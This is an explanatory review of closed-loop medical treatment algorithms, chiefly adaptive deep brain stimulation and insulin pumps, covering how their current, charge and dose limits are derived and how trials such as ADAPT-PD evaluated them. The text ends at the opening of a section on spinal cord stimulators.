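# Algorithms that adjust medical treatment on patients, and how their safety limits are set

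## How a treatment adjusts itself to a patient

In most medical treatments, a clinician picks a setting and later revises it. Some devices and dosing programs revise the setting themselves during treatment. For example, a brain stimulator can change its current, an insulin pump its dose, and an anaesthesia machine the concentration of its gas. Engineers call such a system a closed loop because it measures the patient, changes the treatment according to the measurement, and measures again. A system that doesn't use measurements of the patient to adjust the treatment is open-loop.

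Most neuromodulation, the treatment of disease by altering nerve activity (here mostly with electrical pulses), is still open-loop. Lampert, Baker and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* that clinicians mostly program steady high-frequency stimulation and adjust it based on what patients tell them. Closed-loop stimulators are already used for epilepsy and movement disorders, and are in trials for chronic pain, stroke rehabilitation and depression.

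### The parts of a closed loop

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) for Parkinson's disease illustrates the parts of a self-adjusting treatment well. A surgeon implants electrodes deep in the brain, and a pulse generator sends current through them. In adaptive DBS, the same electrodes also record brain activity. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how one stimulator, Medtronic's Percept, does this in a clinical trial. The paper labels the stimulator's parts using terms from *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), published by the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

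The sensor picks up the combined electrical activity of the neurons around the electrode and computes its strength in a narrow band of frequencies, somewhere between 8 and 30 Hz. That strength tends to rise as a patient's medication wears off and movement becomes slow and stiff. The target is a pair of thresholds for this signal. The control rule is short: above the upper threshold, raise the current; below the lower threshold, reduce it; in between, leave it alone. The output is the amplitude of the current, which by default climbs over 2.5 minutes and falls over 5. (The same device has a faster mode, with one threshold, that moves the current up or down in a quarter of a second.)

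Two further parts exist because the first four can go wrong. One is the hard limit, a ceiling or floor on the output that the algorithm cannot change. In the Percept trial, a clinician finds both for each patient. The ceiling is the highest amplitude that controls symptoms with minimal side effects, and the floor is the lowest amplitude that still controls symptoms. The range between them can be narrow. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), it ran on average from 1.71 to 2.28 milliamperes (mA) in patients who had previously received a steady 2.04 mA.

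The same case series shows why even a sensible control rule needs a ceiling on the current. Body movement contaminates the recording in a way that looks like a stronger symptom signal. In a patient with dyskinesia, the involuntary writhing that too much treatment can cause, this false signal may raise the current, which worsens the dyskinesia and so strengthens the false signal. The ceiling stops this loop, but the clinician may then have to lower the ceiling, as Busch and colleagues did for one patient.

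The remaining part is the fallback setting, which takes over when the loop breaks. In FDA's example, if a sensor comes loose, a drug pump can alert the user and continue at a preset level. The fallback level can also vary. According to *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes*, after more than 20 minutes without a glucose reading, the Omnipod 5 insulin pump can drop to the lower of its own calculated background rate and the one the user programmed. Patients in the Percept trial could switch to a fallback manually, by pausing the adaptive mode at any time and returning to their old continuous settings.

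### Three things called adaptive

The stimulator just described is adaptive in the sense that its output follows the patient's state within seconds or minutes. But the rule that sets the output is fixed, so the same signal will lead to the same response next month unless a clinician reprograms the device.

"Adaptive" can also describe a search for one patient's best settings, which takes hours to weeks. Grado, Johnson and Netoff (2018), in *Bayesian adaptive dual control of deep brain stimulation in a computational model*, separate the two kinds of adjustment into an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop delivers the stimulation. The outer loop picks a value for one of the inner loop's parameters, such as the threshold at which stimulation starts, lets the inner loop run with it for a while, measures the effect on the symptom signal, and picks another value. They used a simulated patient,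 so a few seconds of signal were enough to score a setting. Real patients take longer; in the study by Busch and colleagues, they had about eight programming visits on average, and one had 13, before the settings were satisfactory or the patient went back to continuous stimulation. *Gaussian-process-based Bayesian optimization for neurostimulation interventions in rats* lists the electrical contact, amplitude, pulse frequency, pulse width and timing as settings to search, and each one multiplies the number of combinations.

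A third usage comes from software regulation. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, for instance when new cases enter its training data and the manufacturer deploys the updated version. The treatment policy therefore shifts over months or years as data from many patients accumulate. This creates a hazard that the other two lack, because a patient's treatment can change even though nothing about that patient has changed.

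The vocabularies collide. By FDA's 2019 definition, the "adaptive" stimulator with its fixed thresholds is a locked algorithm.

### Adaptation and exploration

The distinction between adaptation and exploration matters more for safety than the time scale does. From here on, *adaptation* means changing the treatment by a rule fixed in advance, within a range already judged safe. *Exploration* means trying a setting whose effect on the patient is uncertain, partly to learn from it.

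Control engineers have studied the difference since about 1960, when the engineer Feldbaum gave the name "dual control" to the problem of steering a system while finding out how it responds. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through what is perhaps its smallest case. Their example is abstract, but it reads easily as a dosing problem. Let x be a symptom's distance from its target and u the size of the dose that should bring it to zero. The effect of one unit of dose is uncertain: the controller has a mean estimate μ for it, with variance σ². A controller that treats the estimate as the truth gives

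u = μx / (U + μ²),

where U is a penalty on large doses. A cautious controller adds the uncertainty to the denominator:

u = μx / (U + μ² + σ²).

With x = 10, μ = 1, U = 1 and σ² = 8, the confident controller gives 5 units and the cautious one gives 1. The larger dose also teaches the controller more about the patient. The uncertainty that remains after a dose u is σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q), where Q is the variance of the random noise. For Q = 1, it falls from 8 to 0.04 after the confident dose, but only to 0.89 after the cautious one. As σ² increases further, the cautious dose shrinks towards zero, so the controller neither treats the patient nor learns. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

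Both controllers learn only as a by-product of dosing, because neither formula includes a term for the information a dose will provide. A dual controller plans at least two steps ahead and counts the value of better information for the next dose, so it sometimes accepts a worse immediate result to learn more about the patient. This planning makes the mathematics intractable in nearly all cases, so working systems use approximations. The example shows that the controller that takes the least risk with each dose can leave a patient untreated indefinitely. However, its only penalty is a smooth cost function, and a medical system must also account for seizures and overdoses.

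How well does the line between adaptation and exploration hold up? Three cases test it.

A clinician who programs a stimulator by trial and error is exploring. Grado and colleagues describe the clinician as the outer loop, with a mental map of settings and effects in place of a statistical model. In a typical visit, by their account, the clinician raises the amplitude on each of four electrode configurations until persistent side effects appear, so the exploration extends even to harm. Exploration on patients is therefore old and accepted. An algorithm changes who picks the next setting, and possibly who is watching when the patient receives it. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) distinguishes control methods that finish exploring before they start the task from methods that do both at once. Ordinary DBS programming is meant to finish exploring first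 and send the patient home on settled values. In practice, exploration can continue after the patient goes home. After the first adaptive settings, some patients in the Busch series had long "off" periods in the morning, painful cramping at night or worse speech, and the clinicians learned of it later.

Insulin pumps that update themselves are harder to classify. The iLet, a dosing program that FDA (2023) cleared for people aged six and over with type 1 diabetes, starts from the user's body weight alone, computes a dose every five minutes, and keeps revising its estimate of how much insulin they need. The Omnipod 5 recalculates its background rate every 72 hours, when the disposable insulin pod is changed, from a weighted average of past daily totals, and can deliver up to four times that rate, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. *First Outpatient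 Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports that the manufacturer limits the algorithm during the first pod and that the rate generally settles after six to nine days.

This is adaptation by the definitions above, because the updating rule is fixed in advance, the doses have ceilings, and each dose is chosen to control the user's glucose. The pump learns passively, as the confident controller does. Still, a new user's response in the first days is about as uncertain as in any search, and a dose has the same effect on the body whether or not it was also meant to provide information. FDA's "locked" label doesn't settle the classification either. The same glucose reading can lead to a different dose in March than in January, so the pump is adaptive if the reading alone counts as the input, but locked if its stored history counts too.

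An algorithm can also search only within an approved range. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation timed to gait phase improves walking*, the current could move only between half and all of the amplitude that clinicians had already found best for the patient. An algorithm that searched such a range for the best value would be exploring, because the effect on walking is unknown, but the uncertainty would mostly be about benefit. This is probably the most defensible form of exploration, but it depends entirely on who judged the range safe, and for whom. A range approved for patients in general is weaker evidence of safety for a particular patient. Separate ranges for each setting can also mislead, because two values that are each acceptable alone may be unacceptable together. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025) point out in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation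 parameters* that tolerability typically depends on the charge delivered, which is proportional to amplitude times pulse width.

### How a search picks the next setting

An algorithm cannot test every combination of settings on a patient, so it has to predict the results of tests it has not run. It usually does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings produce similar responses. A formula called the kernel sets how fast that similarity fades as the settings get further apart. From the results so far, the model computes a predicted response for every untested setting and the uncertainty of that prediction. Bayesian optimization is a search that tests a setting, refits the model, uses the predictions and their uncertainties to choose the next setting, and repeats.

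An invented example shows the choice the algorithm has to make. A patient has tried 1, 2 and 3 mA and rated tremor at 8, 4 and 3 out of 10. Before any test, the model assumes a rating of 5 at every current, with a standard deviation of 2 points. It also assumes a correlation between ratings of 0.61 for currents 1 mA apart and 0.14 for currents 2 mA apart. For simplicity, the ratings contain no noise. The model then predicts a rating of 2.88 at 2.5 mA, which lies between two tested currents, with a standard deviation of 0.27. At 4 mA, which is higher than any tested current, it predicts 4.40 with a standard deviation of 1.44.

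The 2.5 mA setting has the best predicted rating, but testing 4 mA would be more informative because its true rating might be far better or far worse than predicted. Grado and colleagues use a common formula to choose between such settings. It subtracts κ times the prediction's standard deviation from the prediction, and the search tests the setting with the lowest score. With κ = 1, the two settings score 2.6 and 3.0, so the search tests 2.5 mA. With κ = 2, they score 2.3 and 1.5, so it tests 4 mA. The designer sets κ, and a larger value makes the search more willing to test uncertain settings on the patient. Grado and colleagues chose a smaller κ than the one for which theory guarantees good long-run results, and they expected patients to have little tolerance for exploration.

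The loop also works in live rats. In *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, rats performed a task while receiving stimulation. Each reaction time updated a Gaussian process, and the stimulator switched to the next amplitude a few seconds later. In all six rats, the search settled on an amplitude above zero.

Real responses are much noisier than the ratings in the example. Researchers commonly judge noise using Cohen's d, the average difference a treatment makes divided by the standard deviation of the responses. In simulations by Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, standard Bayesian optimization did not consistently find the best settings when d was below 0.3, and one human DBS effect that they cite had a d of 0.185. The algorithm tested too often at the edges of the permitted range, because the model's uncertainty is greatest there.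 This matters for safety, although it did no damage in the simulations because the researchers had given the algorithm the true safety boundary.

The κ formula itself contains nothing about harm. With κ = 2 it sends the patient to a higher current than anyone has yet tried, for no reason except that nobody has tried it. The protection has to come from a safety constraint, a condition that every setting must meet before the search may test it, and "safe" in such a condition can mean four different things:

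- A fixed ceiling is a number that the output may never exceed, such as the clinician's upper limit on the stimulator's current.
- A limit on predicted harm rules out a dose when a model forecasts a bad result from it, such as low blood glucose within the hour.
- A tolerated rate of harm is a share of patients, say one in four, whom the designers of a trial allow to have a serious side effect at the dose they are looking for.
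- A learned boundary is an estimate, made from the patient's own responses while the search is running, of where settings stop being tolerable.

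## Fixed limits on current, charge and dose

A fixed ceiling is the easiest safety constraint to state, but somebody has to choose the number. For a brain stimulator, the ceiling could be based on any of four current levels. The first is the level that permanently damages the tissue around the electrode. The second, which is much lower, is the level at which side effects can start, such as slurred speech or muscle contractions. These usually stop when the current is reduced. The third is the highest level the patient tolerates, which can be above the second because a patient may accept a mild side effect. The fourth is the device's maximum output, which depends on its circuits and not on how much current is safe for the brain.

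These levels can be far apart. Suppose an ordinary DBS contact with a surface area of 0.06 cm² delivers 3 mA in pulses of 60 microseconds (µs). Each pulse carries 3 mA × 60 µs = 0.18 microcoulombs (µC) of charge. Dividing this by the surface area gives a charge density of 3 µC/cm², a tenth of the commonly cited damage limit of 30 µC/cm². With this contact and pulse width, each milliamp adds 1 µC/cm², so it would take 30 mA to reach the damage limit.

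| Level | Current at 60 µs | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Commonly cited damage limit | 30 mA | Animal experiments |
| Maximum of two older Medtronic stimulators | 21 mA (10.5 V at 500 ohms) | Device specification |
| Highest current tested in one clinical protocol | 5 or 6 mA | Clinicians' judgement |
| Average start of lasting side effects | 4.6 mA | 15 patients with Parkinson's disease |

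The side-effect figure comes from *Pulse duration settings in subthalamic stimulation for Parkinson's disease* by Steigerwald, Timmermann and colleagues (2017), who raised the current until a side effect was still present after two minutes. A sixteenth participant did not tolerate the reprogramming and withdrew before providing any data, so the average may leave out an unusually sensitive person. The clinical protocol is from *Electrophysiological signatures predict the therapeutic window of deep brain stimulation electrode contacts*, in which a neurologist raised the current to the highest level that the patient tolerated or the highest considered safe. Both papers call their limit the "side-effect threshold", so a designer who copied a ceiling from the literature could easily confuse the first lasting side effect with the limit of tolerance.

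More serious harm can begin at a lower current than discomfort does. *Acute unilateral DBS of the basolateral amygdala does not affect motricity* reports that rats showed signs of pain only at 400 microamps (µA), but earlier work had linked currents above 150 µA in the same brain region to bursts of seizure-like activity.

### Where the damage limit comes from

Much of the evidence comes from cats. McCreery, Agnew and colleagues (1990), in *Charge density and charge per phase as cofactors in neural injury*, placed platinum electrodes of 0.002 to 0.5 cm² over the cortex. Ten days later they stimulated continuously for seven hours at 50 pulses per second. Each pulse had two 400 µs phases, the second reversing the current to balance the charge. They found that injury depended jointly on the charge per phase, Q, and the charge density, D, which is Q divided by the electrode's area, A.

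Shannon (1992), in *A model of safe levels for electrical stimulation*, summarized such data in a formula. On a plot of log D against log Q, a straight line separates the settings that caused damage from those that did not:

log D = k − log Q

The logarithms are to base 10, with D in µC/cm² and Q in µC, and k fixes the position of the line. Moving log Q to the left gives D × Q = 10^k. Because D = Q/A, this becomes Q²/A = 10^k, and the limits for a given electrode are

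Q_max = √(A × 10^k) and D_max = √(10^k / A).

An electrode with four times the area may therefore carry twice the charge, but at half the charge density. Shannon proposed a k between 1.5 and 2.0. According to *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation*, values from 1.5 to 1.8 are the most common. For the 0.06 cm² contact, Shannon's range gives a limit of 23 to 41 µC/cm².

The limit of 30 µC/cm² is Medtronic's. Kuncel and Grill (2004), in *Selection of stimulus parameters for deep brain stimulation*, explain that it came from several animal studies, including the cat experiments, as the highest charge density that stayed out of the damaging region for a 0.06 cm² contact. This corresponds to a k of 1.73. With the same k, the limit would be 10 µC/cm² for a 0.5 cm² electrode and 60 µC/cm² for a 0.015 cm² electrode. The limit of 30 µC/cm² is therefore specific to one contact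 size, although people often quote it as a property of brain tissue.

Kuncel and Grill question the basis of the limit even for that contact. The animal data came from pulse frequencies much lower than those used in DBS, and the threshold for damage depends on frequency. Post-mortem studies of DBS patients found little tissue damage, but those patients' settings were well below the limit, so the studies can't show that the limit is safe. The charge also concentrates at the edges of the contact. In Kuncel and Grill's computer model, about a quarter of the surface carried more than the average current density.

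Duration is also a problem. Seven hours of stimulation at 50 pulses per second delivers 1.26 million pulses. DBS at the usual 130 pulses per second delivers that many in under three hours and continues for years.

The formula fits small electrodes worst. For a microelectrode of 2,000 square micrometres, it permits about 38 nanocoulombs (nC) per phase with k = 1.85, while a flat limit of 30 µC/cm² permits 0.6 nC. Researchers who found damage at low charges proposed a limit of 4 nC for electrodes smaller than this. That limit may be too strict to be useful, because *Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* puts the charge needed to restore sensation or movement at 3 to 10 nC. For larger electrodes, the formula itself can be too strict. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* reports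 no stimulation damage in living tissue at up to 255 µC/cm² from a coated electrode, for which the formula gave a limit of about 90 µC/cm².

*NeurostimML* (Li, Frederick and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on 385 stimulation settings from 58 studies, about half of them damaging. At best, the formula classified 63.9% correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of its errors were damaging settings labelled as safe. With k = 1.85, it mislabelled more than 60% of the damaging settings this way. The test is a little unfair because the collection includes electrodes and tissues that the cat experiments never covered. The result is strong evidence against using the formula as a general safety check, but weaker evidence about a standard DBS contact at ordinary settings.

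### Boxes and curves

The simplest way to constrain a search is to give each setting its own maximum. With two settings, such as amplitude and pulse width, the permitted region is a rectangle. But charge is amplitude times pulse width, so the damage limit is a curve, and a rectangle will either exclude some safe combinations or allow some harmful ones.

The older Medtronic stimulators allowed up to 10.5 V and up to 450 µs. At a resistance of 500 ohms, the limit of 30 µC/cm² requires voltage times pulse width to stay below 900 V·µs. With both settings at their maximum, the product is 4,725. Kuncel and Grill counted 25,480 combinations of voltage, pulse width and frequency on these devices, of which 12,964 met the limit. A designer could lower the maximum settings until every combination was safe, but keeping the 450 µs pulses would then mean a ceiling of 2 V. That would rule out 3 V at 60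 µs, an ordinary setting that uses a fifth of the permitted charge.

The manufacturer's manual *DBS Amplitude and Pulse Width Limits* plots the voltage limit against pulse width, with a separate curve for each of several resistances, because the current at a given voltage depends on the resistance. One of its examples is 6.1 V at 210 µs. On a 0.06 cm² contact, this gives a charge density of 43 µC/cm² at 500 ohms but only 16 µC/cm² at 1,348 ohms, the average resistance in clinical studies. Even a voltage limit that varies with pulse width is therefore only as accurate as the assumed resistance.

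Side effects follow a different curve from damage. When Steigerwald and colleagues halved the pulse width to 30 µs, the average side-effect threshold rose from 4.63 to 6.87 mA. If side effects depended on current alone, it would have stayed the same, and if they depended on charge alone, it would have doubled. The result fits the Weiss equation, which gives the current needed to excite a nerve fibre:

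I = I₀ (1 + T/PW)

Here PW is the pulse width, I₀ is the current that would be enough with an endlessly long pulse, and T is a time constant of the fibre. The two averages give I₀ = 2.4 mA and T = 56 µs. At 90 µs, the predicted threshold is then 3.9 mA. An algorithm that kept the current at a comfortable 4.5 mA and lengthened the pulses from 60 to 90 µs would cross the side-effect boundary without raising the current at all. (Two points always fit an equation with two unknowns, so this is an illustration and not a test of the equation.)

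Charge may not be the right quantity to limit for every kind of stimulation. *Energy-dependent cortical injury thresholds in high-frequency transcortical electrical stimulation* describes an experiment on 32 rats with brief, high-frequency pulse trains. The depth of injury increased with the energy of the stimulation, which grows with the square of the current, and total charge did not independently predict the depth. The groups had only four rats each, and the comparison at equal charge was not statistically significant. If the result holds, short pulses of high current would be more dangerous in this kind of stimulation than a charge limit implies.

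### Limits on speed and on the total

A ceiling on the current does not limit how fast the current may rise. The rate matters because side effects take time to appear. If the current rises at r milliamps a minute and a side effect appears t minutes after the current reaches a harmful level, the current will have overshot that level by r × t. At 0.5 mA a minute and a delay of two minutes, the overshoot is 1 mA. In the trial by Steigerwald and colleagues, the current that caused side effects was on average only 2.32 mA above the current that relieved rigidity, at a pulse width of 60 µs.

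A maximum step and a minimum wait can give a search the same protection. With a maximum step of 0.5 mA, the search in the tremor example could not have jumped straight from 3 mA to 4 mA. Clinicians already adjust current this way, typically in steps of 0.5 or 1 mA. But the wait only helps with effects that appear quickly. Kuncel and Grill note that rigidity responds within a minute, but slowness of movement can take hours or days to respond fully, and dystonia (sustained, involuntary muscle contractions) can take days to months. If some harms are equally slow, no practical wait will be long enough for them to appear before the next step.

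Cumulative limits restrict the total over a period, such as a day. They are essential for drugs that stay in the body, since several permitted doses of insulin can add up to an overdose. There is a plausible case for them in brain stimulation too, but nobody has established a number. Daily accumulated charge was among the best predictors of damage in the analysis by Li and colleagues, with a median of 0.7 coulombs in the damaging entries and 0.1 in the others. But an ordinary treatment of 3 mA at 60 µs and 130 pulses per second delivers about 2 coulombs a day. The medians can't be used as a limit because they mix electrodes of very different sizes.

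Human data on long-term exposure to microelectrodes are also limited. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* describes five people who received more than 170 million pulses over 2 to 10 years. All five had brief sensations that outlasted the stimulation, but none of these was painful or needed treatment. In closely monitored sessions, the group received a total of 623 hours of stimulation, less than one DBS patient receives in a month. The review concludes that these data do not establish a safe exposure for continuous use.

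### The case for fixed limits

The best reason to keep fixed limits despite these weaknesses is that they work whether or not anyone understands the algorithm. A circuit that cannot deliver more than 5 mA will stay within that limit even after a software update, a faulty sensor reading or a wrong prediction.

Engineers can also test whether a program respects such limits. In *Fuzzing the brain*, Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks that turn camera images into stimulation for visual prostheses. They wrote each limit as an inequality. For one retinal implant, no electrode could deliver more than 0.628 µC, the electrodes together could not exceed 6 mA, and no more than 100 could be active at once. The limit on total current matters because 100 electrodes at 70 µA each would deliver 7 mA, even if each electrode met its own limit. They then repeatedly distorted the input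 images and looked for outputs that broke a limit. They found many, in networks trained without explicit safety constraints. Such a test can't prove that no violations remain, so the device still needs a limit outside the learning software.

That outer limit can hide problems. Downing and colleagues point out that when a device's built-in software reduces an unsafe output to a safe one, nobody learns that the network was unsafe. This reduction could also mislead an algorithm searching for the best setting. If the algorithm requests 8 mA and the device delivers 5 mA without reporting the change, the algorithm will record the patient's response as a response to 8 mA.

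In current DBS systems, exceeding the charge-density limit usually triggers a warning rather than blocking the setting. The programming software described in Boston Scientific's *Physician Manual* warns the clinician when a setting would exceed 30 µC/cm² but allows stimulation to continue. Abbott also describes a warning screen, and notes that its system can use settings outside the range used in its clinical studies. A warning is reasonable when a clinician reads it and decides whether to proceed. An algorithm that picks its own settings needs either a hard limit at that threshold or a person who must approve going past it.

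### One ceiling for different patients

The main objection to fixed limits is that they do not vary with the electrode's location or the patient. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge note that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that sensitivity differs between patients. A ceiling of 30 µC/cm² does not protect against such seizures.

Lowering the ceiling for everyone can leave some patients without any benefit. *Outcomes of Interventional-MRI Versus Microelectrode Recording-Guided Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that, at the lowest contact in the MRI group, side effects began at an average of 2.6 V and benefit at 1.5 V, each with a standard deviation of 0.9 V. If both thresholds are roughly normally distributed, a ceiling of 1.7 V would spare about five patients in six from side effects. But it would also withhold any benefit from about four in ten, because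 their symptoms only start to improve above 1.7 V.

Much of this variation is anatomical. *Analysis of patient-specific stimulation with segmented leads in the subthalamic nucleus* modelled how far the stimulation spread in nine patients. Slurred speech and muscle contractions appeared when the stimulation reached the motor fibres beside the target. Three patients had no side effects with the best directional setting, even though the stimulation spread about a millimetre beyond the target.

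Setting the ceiling just below each patient's measured side-effect threshold is better than using a population ceiling, but the measurement can go out of date. *Intraoperative vs. Postoperative Side-Effects-Thresholds During Pallidal and Thalamic DBS* compared thresholds measured during surgery with those measured afterwards. The group results did not differ significantly, but individual patients' thresholds had moved by 0.5 to 3.5 mA in either direction. The paper therefore recommends repeating the full test after surgery. A personal ceiling likewise needs a date on the measurement and a rule for when to measure again.

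## Limits in brain and spinal stimulators that respond to the body

Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease depends on a maximum current that a clinician finds for each patient by testing. For months afterward, at home, the device raises and lowers the current within that limit by itself, in response to a recorded brain signal.

### How adaptive DBS sets the current

The signal is usually beta activity, a rhythm of 13 to 30 Hz, though the Percept stimulator also accepts slower rhythms down to 8 Hz. The clinician picks a peak in the patient's recording, and the device tracks the strength of a band 5 Hz wide around it. In ADAPT-PD, Medtronic's trial of the device, Stanslaski and colleagues report that clinicians found a usable peak in 85% of patients on medication and 92% off it, but found one on both sides of the brain in only 65% and 78%, respectively. Some doctors had checked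 for a peak before enrolling patients, so the true figures may be lower.

The device has two control rules. Dual-threshold mode slowly adjusts the current to keep the signal between an upper and a lower threshold. The clinician sets this up in four steps:

1. With the patient off medication, find the upper current limit (the ceiling).
2. With the patient on medication, find the lower current limit (the floor).
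3. Off medication, run the stimulator at the lower current limit for 30 seconds. The average signal becomes the upper threshold.
4. Still off medication, run it at the upper current limit for 30 seconds. The average signal becomes the lower threshold.

Suppose the current limits are 2 and 3 mA, and the signal averages 1.8 microvolts (µV) at 2 mA and 1.0 µV at 3 mA. If the signal later reaches 2.0 µV, the lower current is no longer enough, so the device raises the current. If the signal drops to 0.8 µV, it is weaker than it was at 3 mA without medication. Medication is presumably helping to weaken the signal, so the device reduces the current.

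The clinician tests the ceiling while the patient is off medication, but dyskinesia is most likely when medication and stimulation are both strong. A current that was harmless in the morning test may therefore be too high an hour after a dose, and the patient depends on the device to respond to the signal and lower the current in time. The clinician reduces this risk by examining the patient again once the medication has taken effect.

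Single-threshold mode responds to bursts of beta activity that last more than 500 milliseconds. When the signal stays above the threshold for 200 to 500 milliseconds, the current rises to the upper limit in 250 milliseconds. It falls to the lower limit just as fast when the signal drops below the threshold. If both sides of the brain have a usable signal, a signal that crosses the threshold on one side changes the current on both.

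In ADAPT-PD, the current limits in dual-threshold mode were on average 0.9 mA apart, so going from the lower limit to the upper one over the default 2.5 minutes raises the current by 0.36 mA a minute. Single-threshold mode makes a similar change about 500 times as fast. This is acceptable because the clinician has already tested the current it ends at, but it would be unsafe if the algorithm were searching for the right current. The fast change can still cause tingling, so clinicians can lengthen the ramp.

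The lower limit protects against too little treatment. Earlier adaptive systems could reduce the current to zero, and in at least one study patients' symptoms sometimes returned.

The device may change only the amplitude, within the upper and lower current limits. The pulse width, frequency, contacts, thresholds, ramp times and the limits themselves stay as the clinician set them. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for the US approval, the software accepts any value from 0 to 25.5 mA for either current limit. That maximum is more than five times the average current at which lasting side effects began in the study by Steigerwald and colleagues. The protection therefore comes almost entirely from the limits the clinician enters.

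### The ADAPT-PD trial

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports on 68 people who were already stable on continuous DBS. Participants first spent a month on their usual settings. Clinicians then took up to two months to adjust both adaptive modes. Participants who found both modes acceptable used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who accepted only one mode used that one. Participants could then stay on adaptive DBS for about ten more months.

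Of the 68 participants, 15 dropped out during enrolment and screening, mostly because clinicians found no usable signal. Fifty-two began set-up, and 45 reached the 30-day evaluation, 30 of them with both modes.

The main outcome was time with good symptom control, the hours when treatment is working and the patient has no troublesome dyskinesia. Participants recorded their state in a diary every half-hour for at least three days. A mode counted as a success for a patient if this time was no more than two hours a day shorter than on continuous DBS. The results below come from the FDA, except for the side effects, which come from *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, Medtronic's overview of the trial for clinicians.

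| | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients evaluated | 40 | 35 |
| Success among those evaluated | 91% | 79% |
| Success if patients who rejected the mode during set-up also count | 79% | 64% |
| Average change in time with good control | +1.3 hours a day | +0.6 hours a day |
| Preferred this mode to continuous DBS | 70% | 67% |
| Preferred continuous DBS | 10% | 21% |
| Had a stimulation-related side effect | 12.5% | 23% |

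The criterion for success is lenient. In its summary, FDA treats a gain of one hour a day as clinically significant, yet a patient could lose nearly two hours of good control and still count as a success. The original criterion allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation, which FDA noticed during its review made a false positive too likely. The two-hour margin replaced it after the trial, so a formal statistical test isn't possible. When patients who rejected the mode during set-up are also counted, the lower confidence bound for single-threshold mode is 46%, below the trial's original goal of 50%.

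The extra 1.3 hours is the most attractive result and the hardest to interpret. Participants did not know which adaptive mode they had, but they knew whether they were on adaptive or continuous DBS, and they filled in the diaries themselves. Continuous DBS always came first, so the trial cannot separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of time. The adaptive settings also received up to two months of new adjustments, while the continuous settings received none. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* that reprogramming ordinary DBS typically seems to bring gains of about this size, although the data are limited. A fair test would give both treatments the same programming time and hide from patients which one is running.

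The choice of participants also limits the results. All of them had responded well to DBS and had stable settings, so a clinician already knew roughly which currents suited them. The trial provides little evidence about people who have just received an implant.

Medtronic's overview states that 98% of patients preferred adaptive DBS. This figure comes from the 44 of 45 patients who chose to continue after the evaluation, but anyone who went back to continuous DBS had to leave the study. When the researchers asked about preference directly, the figures were 67% and 70%. Koeglsperger and colleagues also report that patients were almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode that had shortened their time with good control as one that had lengthened it. The diary may not capture something that patients value, such as steadier symptoms, or patients' expectations could explain the pattern.

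The safety data in FDA's summary cover 85 people, because they include 17 with electrodes that steer the current in one direction. Of the 85, 5% had a stimulation-related adverse event before the adaptive phase, 56% during set-up, and 28% during the evaluation. The most common problems during set-up were dyskinesia, in 16 people, and worsening Parkinson's symptoms, in 13. Both would be expected when the current is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Most events resolved after reprogramming or a pause.

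The comparison with the baseline month overstates the risk of adaptation, because any reprogramming of DBS causes side effects and nobody was reprogramming the stimulators during that month. Still, side effects were most frequent while clinicians were looking for the right limits. Setting up a device that only adapts requires a period of trying out limits, which caused most of the problems in this trial.

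Bronte-Stewart and colleagues report no serious device-related events through the long-term follow-up. FDA's summary also covers an optional later phase and lists one participant's fall and spinal fracture during that phase as serious device-related events.

### The 2025 approvals and later studies

FDA approved adaptive DBS on 20 February 2025, after it had gone on sale in Japan in 2020 and in Europe in January 2025. FDA wrote that the trial's limitations prevented a definitive conclusion about whether adaptive DBS is more effective than continuous DBS. It approved the feature as an option for carefully selected patients, partly because the current always stays within the clinician's limits and the patient can always pause the adaptive mode. It also called for regular visits during at least the first two months and quick access to unscheduled ones. Percept stimulators already contained the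 feature but had it disabled, so clinicians could turn it on in people who had received their implants earlier.

There is still little evidence from everyday use. In the series by Busch and colleagues, eight patients answered short questionnaires at home during two weeks of continuous DBS and two weeks of adaptive DBS. Average well-being improved on adaptive DBS, but the improvement in general movement was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). Three of the eight individually improved significantly on both measures, and six chose to stay on adaptive DBS. All eight knew which treatment they were receiving.

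Koeglsperger and colleagues describe a blinded crossover study that used gamma activity, a faster rhythm of about 60 to 90 Hz that follows the effect of medication. Adaptive DBS reduced the time patients spent with their most bothersome symptoms and did not worsen other symptoms. According to *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, stimulation that responded to the length of beta bursts improved gait and reduced freezing, but no more than continuous DBS did. Koeglsperger and colleagues recommend continuous DBS as the default for any patient without a reliable signal, which seems right on this evidence.

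### Spinal stimulators that hold a nerve response steady

Spinal cord stimulators treat chronic pain through electrodes that lie just outside the cord. The cord shifts when the patient bends, coughs or lies down. As it moves closer to the electrodes, the same current activates more nerve fibres, and a comfortable setting can suddenly cause a jolt.

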